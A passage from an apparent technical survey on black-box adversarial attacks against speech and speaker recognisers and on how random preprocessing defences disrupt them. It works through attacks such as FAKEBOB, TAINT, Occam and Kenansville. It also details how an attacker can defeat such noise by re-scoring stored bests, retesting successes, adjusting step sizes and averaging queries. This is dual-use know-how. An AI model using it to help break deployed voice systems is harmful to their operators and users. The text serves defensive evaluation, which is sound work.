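If a particle then finds a real improvement, with a true loss of 4.197, its reading will beat the stored value only about 7% of the time. It would beat a fresh reading of the old best 64% of the time.

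The problem gets worse as the run continues, because the attack replaces its stored best score only when it gets a lower reading. If 30 iterations pass without any real progress, the lowest of the 750 readings will be about 3.2 standard deviations too low. The same improvement would then have a 0.4% chance of beating it.

In this example, the position with the lucky score is exactly as good as the others, but the swarm keeps moving towards it and ignores better positions nearby. Each particle's personal best has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the lowest of its 30 readings would also be about two standard deviations too low. Chen and colleagues suspect that this kind of instability explains SirenAttack's limited success against random transformations on speaker recognisers.

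A restart could remove some of the luck from the best score if the next run starts by querying the previous best candidate again. A defender who tests with a swarm should therefore check what the implementation stores, because this could affect the result as much as the noise level does.

### Evolution strategies and the sampling distribution

An evolution strategy draws its candidates from a random cloud and uses their scores to move the cloud. Natural evolution strategies, described above, keep the size and shape of the cloud fixed. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) adjusts both:

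1. Draw a set of candidates from a Gaussian cloud around the current recording.
2. Query the system with all of them and rank them by loss.
3. Move the centre of the cloud to a weighted average of the better candidates.
4. Enlarge the cloud if recent moves have gone in similar directions, and shrink it if they have cancelled out.
5. Stretch the cloud along directions that have worked, so that later candidates are more likely to explore them.

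The survey *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) reports that Zheng and colleagues combined CMA-ES with cooperative co-evolution, which splits a large problem into groups of variables and works on one group at a time. Splitting is almost unavoidable for audio because CMA-ES uses a covariance matrix to describe how its candidates are spread, and for a one-second recording at 16 kHz the full matrix would have 16,000 rows and 16,000 columns.

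Here noise enters through the ranking in step 2 and then affects the centre, the size and the shape. If noise mostly decides the ranking, the centre moves in random directions. Such movement doesn't trigger the size rule to enlarge the cloud, even though larger steps would make the differences in loss easier to detect. The shape can also stretch along directions that only seemed to work.

The cloud carries over to later generations, and these errors carry over with it. But the search doesn't keep a single lucky score as a record that later candidates have to beat, and the weighted average in step 3 cancels some of the noise.

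### Accepting or rejecting one change at a time

The simple attack loop from the first section is a search with a population of one, as is Square, the random-search attack on image classifiers. Noise matters only when it reverses the sign of the measured difference in score, causing the attack to keep a harmful change or discard a useful one.

In their Theorem 3, Qin and colleagues limit how often this can happen. If h is the true change in the loss, then

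probability of a wrong sign ≤ 2 · L₀ · ν · √d ÷ |h|

where d is the number of dimensions and L₀ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with distance. The bound follows from three steps:

1. The noise can reverse the sign only if it moves the measured difference by at least |h|.
2. A Gaussian noise pattern of size ν has an average length of at most ν√d, so it moves one score by at most L₀ν√d on average. The comparison uses two scores, which doubles this to 2L₀ν√d.
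3. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a positive quantity reaches a given value is at most its average divided by that value. Dividing 2L₀ν√d by |h| gives the bound.

Like Theorem 1, this is only an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that the attacker will make any errors. Qin and colleagues conclude from it that more noise relative to the attacker's step makes wrong signs more likely. That is plausible, but the bound can rise while the true probability stays the same. For example, if a model has learned to ignore random noise, the attacker's comparisons could be almost perfectly reliable even when the bound is high.

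The bound also gives no information when the noise ratio α is above about 0.5, which is the range that matters most to a defender. For a Gaussian search step of size μ, the true change |h| can't be much larger than L₀μ√d, so the bound is always at least about 2α, which reaches 100% at α = 0.5.

Under the linear model from the previous section, the estimated probability of a wrong sign is arctan(√2 · α) ÷ π for a Gaussian search direction.

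| Noise ratio α | Wrong sign, linear model | Lowest possible value of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 30.4% | 200% |
| 2 | 39.2% | 400% |
| 20 | 48.9% | 4,000% |

Even at α = 20, the attack makes the right decision slightly more than half the time, so it still tends to improve, though very slowly. The theorem and the table assume that the attacker scores the current recording again for every comparison. An attacker who reuses a stored score to save queries will run into the lucky-best problem.

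Qin and colleagues tuned several search-based attacks and tested them on ImageNet classifiers with noise of ν = 0.02. The failure rate of Square rose from 0% to only 10.1%, but the rate for SimBA, which tries directions from a fixed set one at a time, rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. Square changes a whole block of the picture at once, which probably produces larger differences in the score. A defence that works against one random search may therefore do little against another.

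### What the attacker can do about the noise

Measuring the stored global best again is the remedy that needs the fewest extra queries. With 25 particles, it adds one query per iteration, or 4%, whereas measuring all 25 personal bests again would double the number of queries. The attacker should discard the original reading, because the attack selected it for being unusually low. Averaging it with one new reading would still leave half of the bias.

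A larger population helps because it contains more good candidates to choose from, and an attack that averages many parents averages their errors too. With 16 equally weighted parents, the random part of a move is a quarter as large as with one. Doubling the population doubles the queries per generation, but unlike repeated readings, the extra queries also test new changes. Averaging across parents needs no extra queries if the attack has already scored them.

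Research on noisy optimisation offers several ways to decide how many queries to use. *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) describes *three-stage CMA-ES* as following a fixed schedule that multiplies the number of readings per candidate by ten at each stage. If it started with one reading per candidate and ran every stage for the same number of generations, it would use 37 times as many queries as a search with single readings throughout.

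Uncertainty-handling CMA-ES increases the number of readings only when it seems necessary. *CMA-ES with Adaptive Reevaluation for Multiplicative Noise* (2024) explains the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Score every candidate and rank them.
2. Pick a few candidates at random and score them again.
3. Measure how far their ranks have moved.
4. If the ranks have changed a lot, take more readings of every candidate in later generations and rank them by their averages.

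Checking 5 of 25 candidates adds 20% to the number of queries, while taking four readings per candidate in step 4 quadruples it. A defender can use the first three steps to measure how well the defence works. If a population from a real attack keeps nearly the same order when scored twice, the noise is too weak to mislead the search.

Two other methods score each candidate only once. Population size adaptation adds candidates until the estimated direction reaches a target accuracy. Learning rate adaptation keeps the population size fixed and makes smaller updates when the signal is weak compared with the noise. *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (2023) reports that this worked well on noisy problems with the default population size. Learning rate adaptation needs no extra queries per generation, but smaller updates usually mean more generations.

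These are general optimisation methods whose assumptions may not hold for attacks on a defended recogniser. Additive noise has the same strength everywhere, while multiplicative noise grows with the score. Noise added to the input disturbs the loss most where the loss is steepest, so its effect can change during the attack. An attacker would probably still gain from adapting the number of readings, but we can't tell how much from the published results.

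### A universal attack on a recogniser that is itself random

The closest evidence from speech recognisers comes from *Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Reif, Bonasera and colleagues, 2025), which looks for one noise pattern that disrupts the transcription of any recording. It focuses mainly on maritime radio, where ships use standard phrases that an attacker could partly anticipate.

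The attack is a genetic search, although the paper's title refers to evolutionary strategies. Each candidate is a four-second pattern of short noise bursts, repeated to fit the length of the recording. In the main setting, the attack scores each of 100 patterns on ten recordings by counting the character errors in the transcripts and subtracting a penalty for loud noise. It then copies the best 20 patterns unchanged into the next generation and uses them as parents. Thirty generations take about 30,000 queries.

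The patterns worked well on Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that always returns the same text for the same audio. With noise limited to half the energy of the speech, they raised the average word error rate on LibriSpeech from 7.1% on clean recordings to 50.5%. The noise was clearly audible, but most of the 19 people in a listening test could understand the speech with little effort.

Whisper was harder to attack. Reif and colleagues describe it as non-deterministic, because the same audio doesn't always produce the same transcript. The attack improved more slowly, and its best score sometimes fell from one generation to the next. They explain that patterns which had worked once failed when reused.

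The attack copies its best patterns unchanged, so their scores could fall only if it measured them again. Repeated measurement is one of the remedies above, and without it, patterns with lucky scores would have stayed at the top. Each score was also an average over ten recordings, which made it about three times less noisy than a score from one recording if the errors were independent.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. Whisper also tolerates noise better than Wav2Vec 2.0, so most changes to a pattern had little effect on its transcripts, which would slow the search even without randomness. The randomness came from the recogniser, not from preprocessing, so it may have been much larger or smaller than a defender would choose.

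Reif and colleagues also found that patterns made on Wav2Vec 2.0 and then played to Whisper caused more errors on average than patterns made on Whisper directly, although the most damaging patterns were made on Whisper. An attacker who can't get reliable scores from the target can therefore search on a deterministic system and use the result as a transfer attack.

### The missing test

None of these studies ran a genetic or swarm attack on a speech recogniser while random preprocessing altered every query. Such a test may exist but is hard to find. Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021), in *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems*, evaluated a related defence on three speech recognisers. The defence uses a neural network to rebuild each recording, starting from a random vector. They report that it gave better accuracy than earlier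 defences against six attacks, both white-box and black-box, but accuracy alone can't show whether it misled a search.

*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* expects defences that withstand gradient-based attacks to also withstand gradient-free ones, because gradient-based attacks are stronger. This is one argument for not testing against gradient-free attacks, but it doesn't cover weaker noise meant only to disrupt the attacker's search.

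A useful test also needs an attack that works well without the defence. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran an untargeted genetic attack for 2,000 rounds on seven undefended speech recognisers. With perturbations about 20 dB below the speech, the attack raised word error rates by only about 7 to 20 percentage points. The large Wav2Vec 2.0 model's error rate, for instance, rose from 2.85% to 11.08%. Removing an increase that small would be weak evidence that a defence protects against a better search.

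The missing test is to run the same attack on the defended recogniser twice, once using stored scores and once re-scoring the best candidates in every generation. If the attack fails only with stored scores, the defence depends on a mistake that an attacker can correct with a few extra queries per generation.

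## Update steps, stopping rules and transcript-only attacks

After estimating a direction, the attacker must decide how far to move the recording and when to stop. Many attacks use settings chosen for systems that always give the same answer for the same recording. On a system with random preprocessing, those settings can make the defence look much stronger or weaker than it is.

### Moving by the sign alone

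FAKEBOB, the speaker-recogniser attack described above, moves every sample by the same amount in each update and uses the gradient estimate only to decide whether to move it up or down. Large errors in the estimate therefore can't enlarge the step, but a nearly worthless estimate still moves a sample as far as a good one.

Suppose each sample's sign is right 51% of the time. With steps of size η, the sample moves η the right way in 51% of updates and η the wrong way in 49%, a net gain of 0.02η per update. After N updates,

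useful drift = 0.02 · η · N

random spread ≈ η · √N

The spread grows more slowly than the drift because random moves partly cancel each other out. The table compares two ways of covering the same distance, before any clipping. The last row assumes speech with an average amplitude of 0.1.

| | 200 steps of 0.0004 | 2,000 steps of 0.00004 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drift | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Random spread | 0.0057 | 0.0018 |
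| Loudness of the perturbation | 24.6 dB below the speech | 32.4 dB below the speech |

Both versions should lower the loss by about the same amount, because the random moves also cancel across thousands of samples. The version with large steps needs a tenth as many queries but leaves far more useless noise in the recording.

A rate of 51% correct signs is realistic. In the linear model of gradient estimation used above, if every sample had an equally steep slope, FAKEBOB would estimate 51.6% of the signs correctly from 25 pairs of queries on an undefended one-second recording. The rate falls to about 51% at a noise ratio α of 1.7 and to 50.1% at α = 20.

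### Smaller steps, decaying steps and momentum

Ten steps of 0.00004 cover the same distance as one step of 0.0004, but they combine ten estimates rather than using one. A decaying step size starts large so that the recording changes quickly, then shrinks so that later errors average out.

Momentum averages the estimates directly:

m_t = β · m_{t−1} + (1 − β) · ĝ_t

Here ĝ_t is the latest gradient estimate and m_t is the running average that sets the direction. With β = 0.9, the running average is about as accurate as the mean of 19 separate estimates. In the example, the share of correct signs would rise from 51% to about 54%.

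Momentum helps less than it seems to, because consecutive updates repeat many of the same errors. At the same step size, the drift grows about 4.3 times and the spread about 3.6 times, so momentum acts mostly like a larger step. If the attacker reduces the step to bring the drift back to 0.0016 after 200 updates, the spread is about 0.0047 instead of 0.0057. This improvement needs no extra queries, but it assumes a constant gradient. In a real attack, the gradient changes as the attacker alters the recording, so old estimates become misleading.

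Liu, Yu and colleagues met this problem in *When Evil Calls*, where they attacked commercial speech recognisers through video-call software. The call altered the audio slightly differently each time, and they note that such noise can cancel the theoretical benefit of momentum. Their attack, TAINT, uses a corrected form called stochastic recursive momentum, which adds the difference between the gradients at the current and previous recordings to the old average.

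This correction normally measures both gradients with the same random draw, so that the noise cancels in the difference. An attacker can't do this when the system makes a fresh draw for every query. If the attack reuses the estimate it stored in the previous round, and the average starts at the first estimate, the formula printed in the paper reduces to the latest estimate, with no averaging. The main experiments don't compare TAINT with and without the correction, so TAINT's success isn't evidence that this kind of momentum overcomes random preprocessing.

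### How clipping discards progress

The attacker clips the recording after each update so that no sample moves too far from the original. With FAKEBOB's limit of 0.002 and steps of 0.0004, a sample reaches the limit after five net steps. Further steps in the right direction then have no effect, but any step in the wrong direction still moves the sample back.

In the example with 51% correct signs, gains and losses soon balance, so the average useful movement settles at about 0.00016, a tenth of the drift without clipping. With smaller steps of 0.00004, the clipping limit is 50 steps away, and the average useful movement after 2,000 updates is about 0.0009.

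An attacker can also add up the unclipped steps and clip only the copy sent to the recogniser. That would raise the result for the 200 large steps from 0.00016 to about 0.0004, as long as the gradient didn't change. If an attack stalls against a defence, the defender should therefore repeat it with smaller steps before concluding that the noise stopped it.

### Stopping at a lucky success

Many attacks stop as soon as the system returns the wanted answer. Suppose a recording produces the target sentence on 5% of random draws. The chance of getting that sentence at least once in 100 queries is

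1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

The attack will almost surely stop and report a success, even though the recording fails on 95% of later submissions.

If a defender counts this as a successful attack, they will underestimate the defence. If they replay the finished recording, they will find that it nearly always fails, but they may then overestimate the defence, because the attacker could have kept improving the recording. Neither result shows how well a more careful attack would do.

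Untargeted attacks have an additional problem, since any wrong transcript counts as a success, including errors caused by the defence itself. If the noise makes the recogniser mistranscribe a clean recording on 5% of draws, 15 submissions of that recording have a 54% chance of producing at least one error. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* reports an extreme case, in which white noise alone made Google's service mistranscribe 35 of 100 one-word clips. The noise brought the sound quality close to the bottom of a standard scale. The defender should apply the same stopping rule to unaltered recordings to separate the attack's effect from the defence's own errors.

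The attacker can avoid most lucky stops by retesting each apparent success. One possible rule is to submit the recording ten more times and accept it only if at least eight submissions work. A recording that works on 90% of draws has a 93% chance of passing, and one that works on 5% almost never passes. The attacker makes the extra queries only after an apparent success, so they add little to a long search.

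Even this rule can accept a recording by luck if the attack applies it often enough. A recording that works half the time has a 5.5% chance of passing a single check, but a 99.6% chance of passing at least one of 100. The final success rate should therefore come from submissions that the search did not use.

An attacker who sees scores can also require the average score to pass the threshold by a margin. If random preprocessing gives the score a standard deviation of 0.006 and the average is 0.012 past the threshold, about 98% of draws would pass, assuming a normal distribution. The attacker has to estimate this average from several readings, because a large margin in a single reading may be due to chance. An attacker who sees only transcripts cannot measure this margin and has to use the share of successful submissions instead.

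Some attackers can replay a recording until it works, so it doesn't have to work every time. Liu and colleagues tested TAINT against Google Assistant while someone else was talking in the call. Their audio worked on the first play in 1 of 10 tests, within three plays in 3 and within ten plays in all 10.

### Following the boundary with transcripts only

An attacker with transcript feedback learns only whether the recogniser returned the target sentence. Targeted attacks of this kind often start from a recording that already produces that sentence but sounds too different from the original. They then try to make the change quieter without losing the sentence. Liu and colleagues write the loss as

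L = size of the perturbation, if the transcript is the target sentence

L = infinity, otherwise

Reducing this loss brings the attack to the decision boundary, where reducing it further would change the transcript. Zheng and colleagues formulate their attack, Occam, as the same kind of problem, with a loss that jumps at the boundary. Their evolution strategy, described above, also adapts the size of its groups of samples as it runs.

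An attack that starts with a recording that already fools the recogniser will almost always end with one, so a success rate of 100% is not very informative. A defence may still help by preventing the attacker from making the perturbation quiet, but this is visible only if the test results include the perturbation's loudness.

TAINT and *PhantomSound* both follow the boundary using Sign-OPT, which changes the direction of the perturbation slightly while keeping its size the same. If the recogniser still returns the target sentence, the boundary is closer to the original audio in the new direction, so a quieter perturbation could work there. Otherwise, the new direction is worse. Each answer is only a yes or a no, so the attack combines answers for many random directions.

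Random preprocessing makes these answers unreliable because the attack tests recordings at the boundary, where a small disturbance can change the result. The sharp boundary becomes a band in which the recogniser returns the sentence on some random draws but not others. Suppose the disturbance moves the apparent boundary by a normally distributed amount, and a new direction shifts the true boundary by a tenth of that amount's standard deviation. A single query then gives the right answer 54% of the time.

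Random preprocessing can also help the attacker. On an undefended recogniser, two failed recordings give the same answer even if one is much closer to success. With random preprocessing, one might work on 30% of draws and the other on 40%, and the attacker could detect the difference by submitting each recording repeatedly. With about 180 submissions of each, the ten-point gap would equal two standard deviations of the measured difference. Returning only text therefore doesn't hide progress completely. This isn't a reason to reject the defence, because an attacker can get similar gradual feedback from an undefended system by adding noise before each submission.

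A speech recogniser can also return no transcript, as Google's service did when *PhantomSound* mixed the words "stop" and "backward". Between two commands there may therefore be a gap where the recogniser returns neither. For this reason, a standard boundary search that started from random noise never finished on two versions of DeepSpeech. *PhantomSound* crosses the gap through intermediate transcripts, keeping a change when it brings the text closer to the target. On a randomised system, keeping a change because of one lucky transcript would create the lucky-best problem described above.

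### Why binary search breaks down

Once an attacker has chosen a direction, they can use binary search to find how loud the perturbation must be. They test the midpoint of a range, discard half the range based on the result, and repeat. If the results are reliable, ten queries narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

Suppose a strength of 0 is the original recording and 1 is the starting perturbation at full strength. The target sentence comes back on 10% of draws at 0.50 and on half of them at 0.60. The search begins at 0.50, and one time in ten the target sentence happens to come back, so the search discards every strength above 0.50. All lower strengths work on fewer than 10% of draws, so most later queries fail and the search usually ends at or just below 0.50. The resulting perturbation is quiet but rarely works, and no later query can bring back the discarded range.

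The opposite mistake harms the attacker less. If a reliable recording at 0.75 happens to fail, the search moves to higher strengths and ends with audio that works but is louder than necessary. However, an attack may repeat the search after each update and keep the quietest result. TAINT's printed algorithm replaces its stored recording only when it finds a quieter one, so a recording that succeeded by chance can remain until the end.

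Repeating each query helps when a recording nearly always works or nearly always fails. If a recording works on 90% of random draws, a majority vote over three submissions gives the right answer 97% of the time. If it works on 55%, a majority vote would need about 270 submissions to be right 95% of the time. The attacker can avoid many of these submissions by looking for a reliable recording instead of the exact boundary between success and failure. For example, the attacker could accept a strength only if at least nine of ten submissions work, and stop testing it after the second failure. A recording that works half the time would pass this test about 1% of the time.

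An attacker can also keep a probability for every possible boundary position and update all of them after each answer. A wrong answer then makes the true position less likely without ruling it out, and later answers can correct the mistake. A defender who tests only ordinary binary search may be measuring how badly the attack handles randomness, and a different search could remove much of the defence's apparent advantage.

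### What the transcript-only attacks show about noise

Video calls provide the closest evidence for a transcript-only search with randomly changed audio. Liu and colleagues recorded the same material ten times over each of five call programs on a fast connection and found that the recordings differed randomly. They suggest that noise reduction, echo cancellation and packet handling all contribute.

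They then ran Occam with every query passing through Zoom. All ten recordings still produced the target sentence, but the perturbations were only 9.42 dB below the original audio, compared with the 15.33 dB they cite from Occam's paper. The perturbations therefore had almost four times as much power relative to the original. Noise would be expected to have this effect on a boundary attack, but Zoom also compresses the sound and removes some frequencies. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from randomness, especially since the two figures come from different experiments.

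TAINT did better, at 16.01 dB below the original with 1,500 queries, compared with 30,000 for Occam. Every recording in the direct tests worked across all five call programs and four commercial speech recognisers. The original audio consisted of sounds such as sirens and road noise, so these loudness figures don't carry over to perturbations hidden in speech. Even so, the result suggests that random changes to every query may not stop an attacker who sees only transcripts. Liu and colleagues don't report the call noise on a scale comparable with a defence noise level ν.

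On a poor connection, with bandwidth of 0.4 megabits per second, a delay of 320 milliseconds and 6% of packets lost, the attack's success against Microsoft's service fell to 5 of 10. Greater random packet loss may have contributed, as may the heavier compression that call software uses on slow connections.

The studies also tested several defences, all of them fixed:

| Attack | Goal | Approximate queries per recording | Noise or preprocessing tested |
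|---|---|---|---|
| Occam, as tested by Liu and colleagues | Targeted | 30,000 | Zoom in the query loop |
| TAINT | Targeted | 1,500 | Call software in the loop, fixed down-sampling |
| *PhantomSound* | Both | 300 untargeted, 1,500 targeted | Fixed down-sampling, rounding and low-pass filtering |
| Kenansville | Untargeted | 15 at most | Cellular network, after the search |

Liu and colleagues tested down-sampling against ten finished TAINT recordings. Lowering the sampling rate from 48,000 to 16,000 Hz and then restoring it stopped all ten. When the attacker knew the rate and rebuilt the recordings for it, 90% worked. When the attacker wrongly guessed 20,000 Hz, 40% still worked. Choosing a new rate at random for each query would make guessing harder, but recordings built for one rate can evidently survive another.

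*PhantomSound* found that down-sampling finished recordings to 8,000 Hz reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 63.3% on Google's service and 92.4% on Microsoft's. Low-pass filtering had little effect. Neither defence was applied while the attack was searching for adversarial audio, so the figures measure only how well they disrupt finished recordings. A randomised filter could also make *PhantomSound* compute new gradient estimates too early, because a single unlucky transcript would make it stop reusing the current estimate.

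Kenansville removes the weakest components of the sound and uses binary search to find how few it needs to remove. The search adjusts only one setting, so 15 queries are enough. According to the paper, the attack can stop sooner if it finds a successful recording. Random preprocessing would therefore expose it to the stopping error. The cellular test sent finished recordings over a network with random packet loss, and many still caused errors. The test didn't cover whether the attack could find such recordings over a noisy connection.

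### Whether identical audio gets identical transcripts

A commercial service may already return different results for the same audio, even without a deliberate defence. If so, attacks that succeed on it work despite some randomness, and a defender should measure that variation before adding more. Direct measurements of such variation are hard to find.

Liu and colleagues provide weak evidence on whether a commercial service gives the same transcript each time it receives the same audio. For IBM's service, they played the audio through a loudspeaker, recorded it and submitted the recording, and they note that the success rates for one, two and three attempts are therefore the same. The service may have given the same transcript each time, but they may also have submitted each recording only once. Their repeated plays to voice assistants don't settle the question, because the sound in the room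 changed between plays. The study of universal attacks described earlier calls Whisper non-deterministic, but this doesn't show how often a commercial service would change its transcript.

The operator can check whether transcripts vary without the preprocessing by switching it off and submitting the same stored file repeatedly. If 100 transcripts are identical, the true rate of different transcripts for that file is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. The test should include both clear speech and recordings close to a decision boundary, where small differences in processing are more likely to change the transcript. Repeating the test on another day would also reveal model updates, which an attacker could mistake for randomness.

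## Testing against an attacker who averages out the randomness

An attacker using expectation over transformation (EOT) submits the same recording several times and averages the scores. A test without EOT measures the defence only against attackers who ignore the randomness.

### What averaging costs

If the attacker takes M readings of a recording x, their average is

(1/M) · Σ L(g_rⱼ(x))

where rⱼ is the defender's random draw for reading j. This average estimates the smoothed loss, and its standard deviation falls with the square root of M. If one reading has a standard deviation of 0.006, four readings reduce it to 0.003 and 36 readings to 0.001.

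Averaging is much easier for an attacker with a copy of the model. An attacker who can only query the service uses 50 queries to get a more accurate estimate of a single number. With a copy, the attacker can compute 50 gradients without contacting the service, and each one gives the slope for all 80,000 samples of a five-second clip.

Query attacks therefore need their own test, even if a gradient attack with plenty of averaging has already succeeded.

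### Repeating a query or trying a new direction

An attacker who estimates gradients can use extra queries to measure the same direction u again or to measure a new one. Qin and colleagues write the repeated version as

ĝ = (1/M) · Σ [L(x + μu + νvⱼ₁) − L(x + νvⱼ₂)] ÷ μ × u

which takes 2M queries for each direction. In the linear model used earlier for gradient estimation, the best choice of M follows in four steps:

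1. Averaging M differences divides the variance of the defence noise by M, which leaves 2α²‖g‖² ÷ M.
2. With n directions, the squared error of the estimate is (d/n) · ‖g‖² · (1 + 2α²/M).
3. A total of B queries pays for n = B ÷ 2M directions.
4. Substituting this for n gives a squared error of (2d/B) · ‖g‖² · (M + 2α²).

For a fixed number of queries, the error is proportional to M + 2α², so M = 1 is always the best choice. Querying a new direction averages out the defence noise as well as repeating an old one does, and it also provides new information about the gradient. With paired differences, the error is proportional to M + α²/2, so M = 1 is still best.

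The table shows M + 2α² for several cases. A lower number means a better estimate for the same number of queries.

| Noise ratio α | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 52 |
| 5 | 51 | 55 | 60 | 100 |
| 20 | 801 | 805 | 810 | 850 |

Repeating readings is wasteful when the noise is weak but makes hardly any difference when the noise is strong. At α = 20, taking ten readings per direction increases the error by only about 1%.

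The calculation assumes that the attacker repeats both queries in every comparison. Repeating a query helps more when many comparisons share its score. Suppose an attacker queries the current recording once and compares 50 new directions with it at α = 20. Half of the defence noise in the estimate comes from that one shared score. Querying the current recording ten times and averaging the scores raises the total from 51 to 60 queries and reduces the squared error by 45%. Using the extra nine queries for new directions would reduce it by only about 15%.

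### When repeats help a search that accepts or rejects changes

A search that accepts or rejects one change at a time can also benefit from repeated queries, because wrong decisions can limit its final result as well as slow it down. Suppose a perturbation consists of many blocks that each help or hurt the attack, and every step proposes to switch one of them. If the attacker judges 70% of the proposals correctly, the search settles with about 70% of the blocks helping. It then switches good blocks to bad as often as bad blocks to good, so further steps at the same accuracy don't improve the result.

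In the linear model at α = 1, averaging ten readings per score instead of taking one would raise the share of correct decisions, and therefore of helpful blocks, from 70% to 87%. Each decision would then need ten times as many readings, so an efficient attacker would start with single readings and add repeats once the search stalls.

### EOT against random noise on images

Qin and colleagues tested EOT on image classifiers with defence noise of ν = 0.02. The attacks were untargeted and limited to 10,000 queries, regardless of how many readings they averaged. NES, ZO-signSGD and Bandit estimated gradients with a search step of μ = 0.001, while the other attacks searched without estimating gradients. The table shows how often each attack failed.

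| Attack | CIFAR-10, M = 1 | CIFAR-10, M = 10 | ImageNet, M = 1 | ImageNet, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Bandit | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

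With α at 20, the linear model predicts that averaging should hardly matter for NES. Averaging did make little difference, leaving NES slightly worse on ImageNet and slightly better on CIFAR-10. But this isn't a clean test of the model, because taking ten readings per direction left NES with a tenth as many updates. Qin and colleagues suggest that the lost updates outweighed the better estimates on ImageNet. A direct test would keep the number of updates the same and compare ten readings of each direction with ten times as many directions.

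Averaging cut Square's failure rate by more than half on both sets of images. Its successful attacks on ImageNet took a mean of 93 queries without averaging and 328 with it, far below the limit of 10,000, so Square had enough queries for the repeats. Most of its failures without averaging were probably searches that had stalled. ECO also searches without gradients but did worse with averaging, so the type of attack alone doesn't determine whether repeats will help.

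Qin and colleagues also let the number of queries grow with M, up to 100,000 for ten readings. NES's failure rate then fell from 48.4% to 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 69.1% on ImageNet. The successful ImageNet attacks used 7,582 queries on average, far below the limit, so many of the failed attacks had probably stalled too.

The tuned results above suggest that a larger search step would probably have helped NES much more than averaging did. In the linear model, raising μ from 0.001 to 0.01 helps as much as averaging 100 readings of every score, and it needs no extra queries. An evaluation that adds EOT to an attack with a tiny search step is therefore still a weak test.

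### Whether averaging has a limited effect

Qin and colleagues conclude that EOT has a limited effect on their defence, and they support this with a theorem as well as the experiments. Their Theorem 2 limits the average squared gradient of the smoothed loss during an attack. For N updates with a constant step size η, the limit has the form

A ÷ (ηN) + η · C

where A depends on the loss function and the size of the allowed perturbation. C contains the effects of the noise. It falls as M grows, but never to zero, because one of its terms is proportional to ν⁴d³ ÷ μ² even with unlimited averaging. Qin and colleagues infer from this term that averaging can't remove the effect of the noise, especially when ν is much larger than μ.

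The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. Like Theorem 1, it gives only an upper limit, and the remaining term is also multiplied by η, which the attacker chooses. Suppose A is 1, C is 100 and the attack makes a million updates. The limit is about 1 with η = 0.01, but 0.02 with η = 0.0001. If the attacker keeps reducing η as the number of updates grows, the limit approaches zero, so the noise doesn't create a floor.

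Their Theorem 1 supports the same conclusion. With unlimited averaging, every score the attacker uses is an exact value of the smoothed loss. The smoothed loss can't change faster than the original loss, so it meets the theorem's only assumption, and the theorem applies as if there were no defence noise. The resulting limit doesn't depend on the noise ratio.

The experiments show that each additional reading helps less than the one before, as with any averaging. The first five readings remove 55% of the standard deviation, and the next five remove only another 13% of the original. In practice, the attacker is limited by the cost of queries and by how easily the smoothed loss can be attacked. Noise strong enough to break every perturbation within the limit ε would still protect the system, no matter how accurately the attacker could measure the smoothed loss.

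### Adaptive attacks on a speaker recogniser

In *SpeakerGuard*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tested their transformations against attackers who knew about them. The attacks on the ten-speaker system were again untargeted. For random transformations, the white-box attacks used EOT, averaging over several draws. For transformations without a usable gradient, such as compression, the attacks ran the real transformation but calculated the gradient as if it had left the audio unchanged.

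The white-box attacks with EOT overcame both audio turbulence, which adds random noise, and FeCo, which randomly clusters feature frames, though in some cases they also had to aim further past the decision boundary. Both defences remained effective against the query attacks FAKEBOB and SirenAttack. Kenansville, which uses only the final decision, overcame turbulence but not FeCo. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Kenansville's distortion, which was large enough to outweigh the added noise.

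FAKEBOB and SirenAttack did not average repeated queries in this test. It differed from the earlier, non-adaptive test only in that their queries passed through the transformation, and the study describes EOT as a technique for the white-box attacks. The finding that random transformations resist adaptive black-box attacks therefore applies to attacks that used their ordinary search and used each noisy score as returned.

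The linear model would predict FAKEBOB's failure. Its perturbations could change each sample by at most 0.002 and were 31.4 dB below the speech. This implies that turbulence at 16 dB had a standard deviation of roughly 0.01. At that level, with its usual search step, FAKEBOB would need about 51 times as many queries, as calculated earlier, but the test allowed only 200 updates of about 50 queries each. Chen and colleagues don't report a test with a larger step.

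SirenAttack's result is even harder to interpret, because the attack also did badly against four fixed transformations: smoothing, down-sampling, low-pass filtering and band-pass filtering. It became more effective only when Chen and colleagues let it change each sample by up to 0.02 instead of 0.002. Since it did badly even without randomness, its failure against turbulence and FeCo is weak evidence that the randomness protected the system.

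Chen and colleagues suggest NATTACK as a better test. It searches for a distribution of perturbations and has broken random defences for images. They left adapting it to speaker recognition for future work.

They also designed an attack specifically for FeCo. It repeats each feature frame of a finished adversarial recording, so that FeCo's clustering should merge the copies and recover the original frames. FeCo recovered nearly the same frames, but in a different order, and EOT worked better than this attack. The result might differ on a speech recogniser, which depends on the order of the frames.

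### Variable bit rates and jagged scores

Variable-bit-rate compression caused similar problems for the query attacks, although it isn't random. When FAKEBOB made its recordings without the compression, the system recognised only 34.6% of them after variable-bit-rate AAC, less than half the share for constant-bit-rate AAC. But variable-bit-rate AAC resisted the attack better than constant-bit-rate AAC when FAKEBOB queried through the compression, as noted in the first section.

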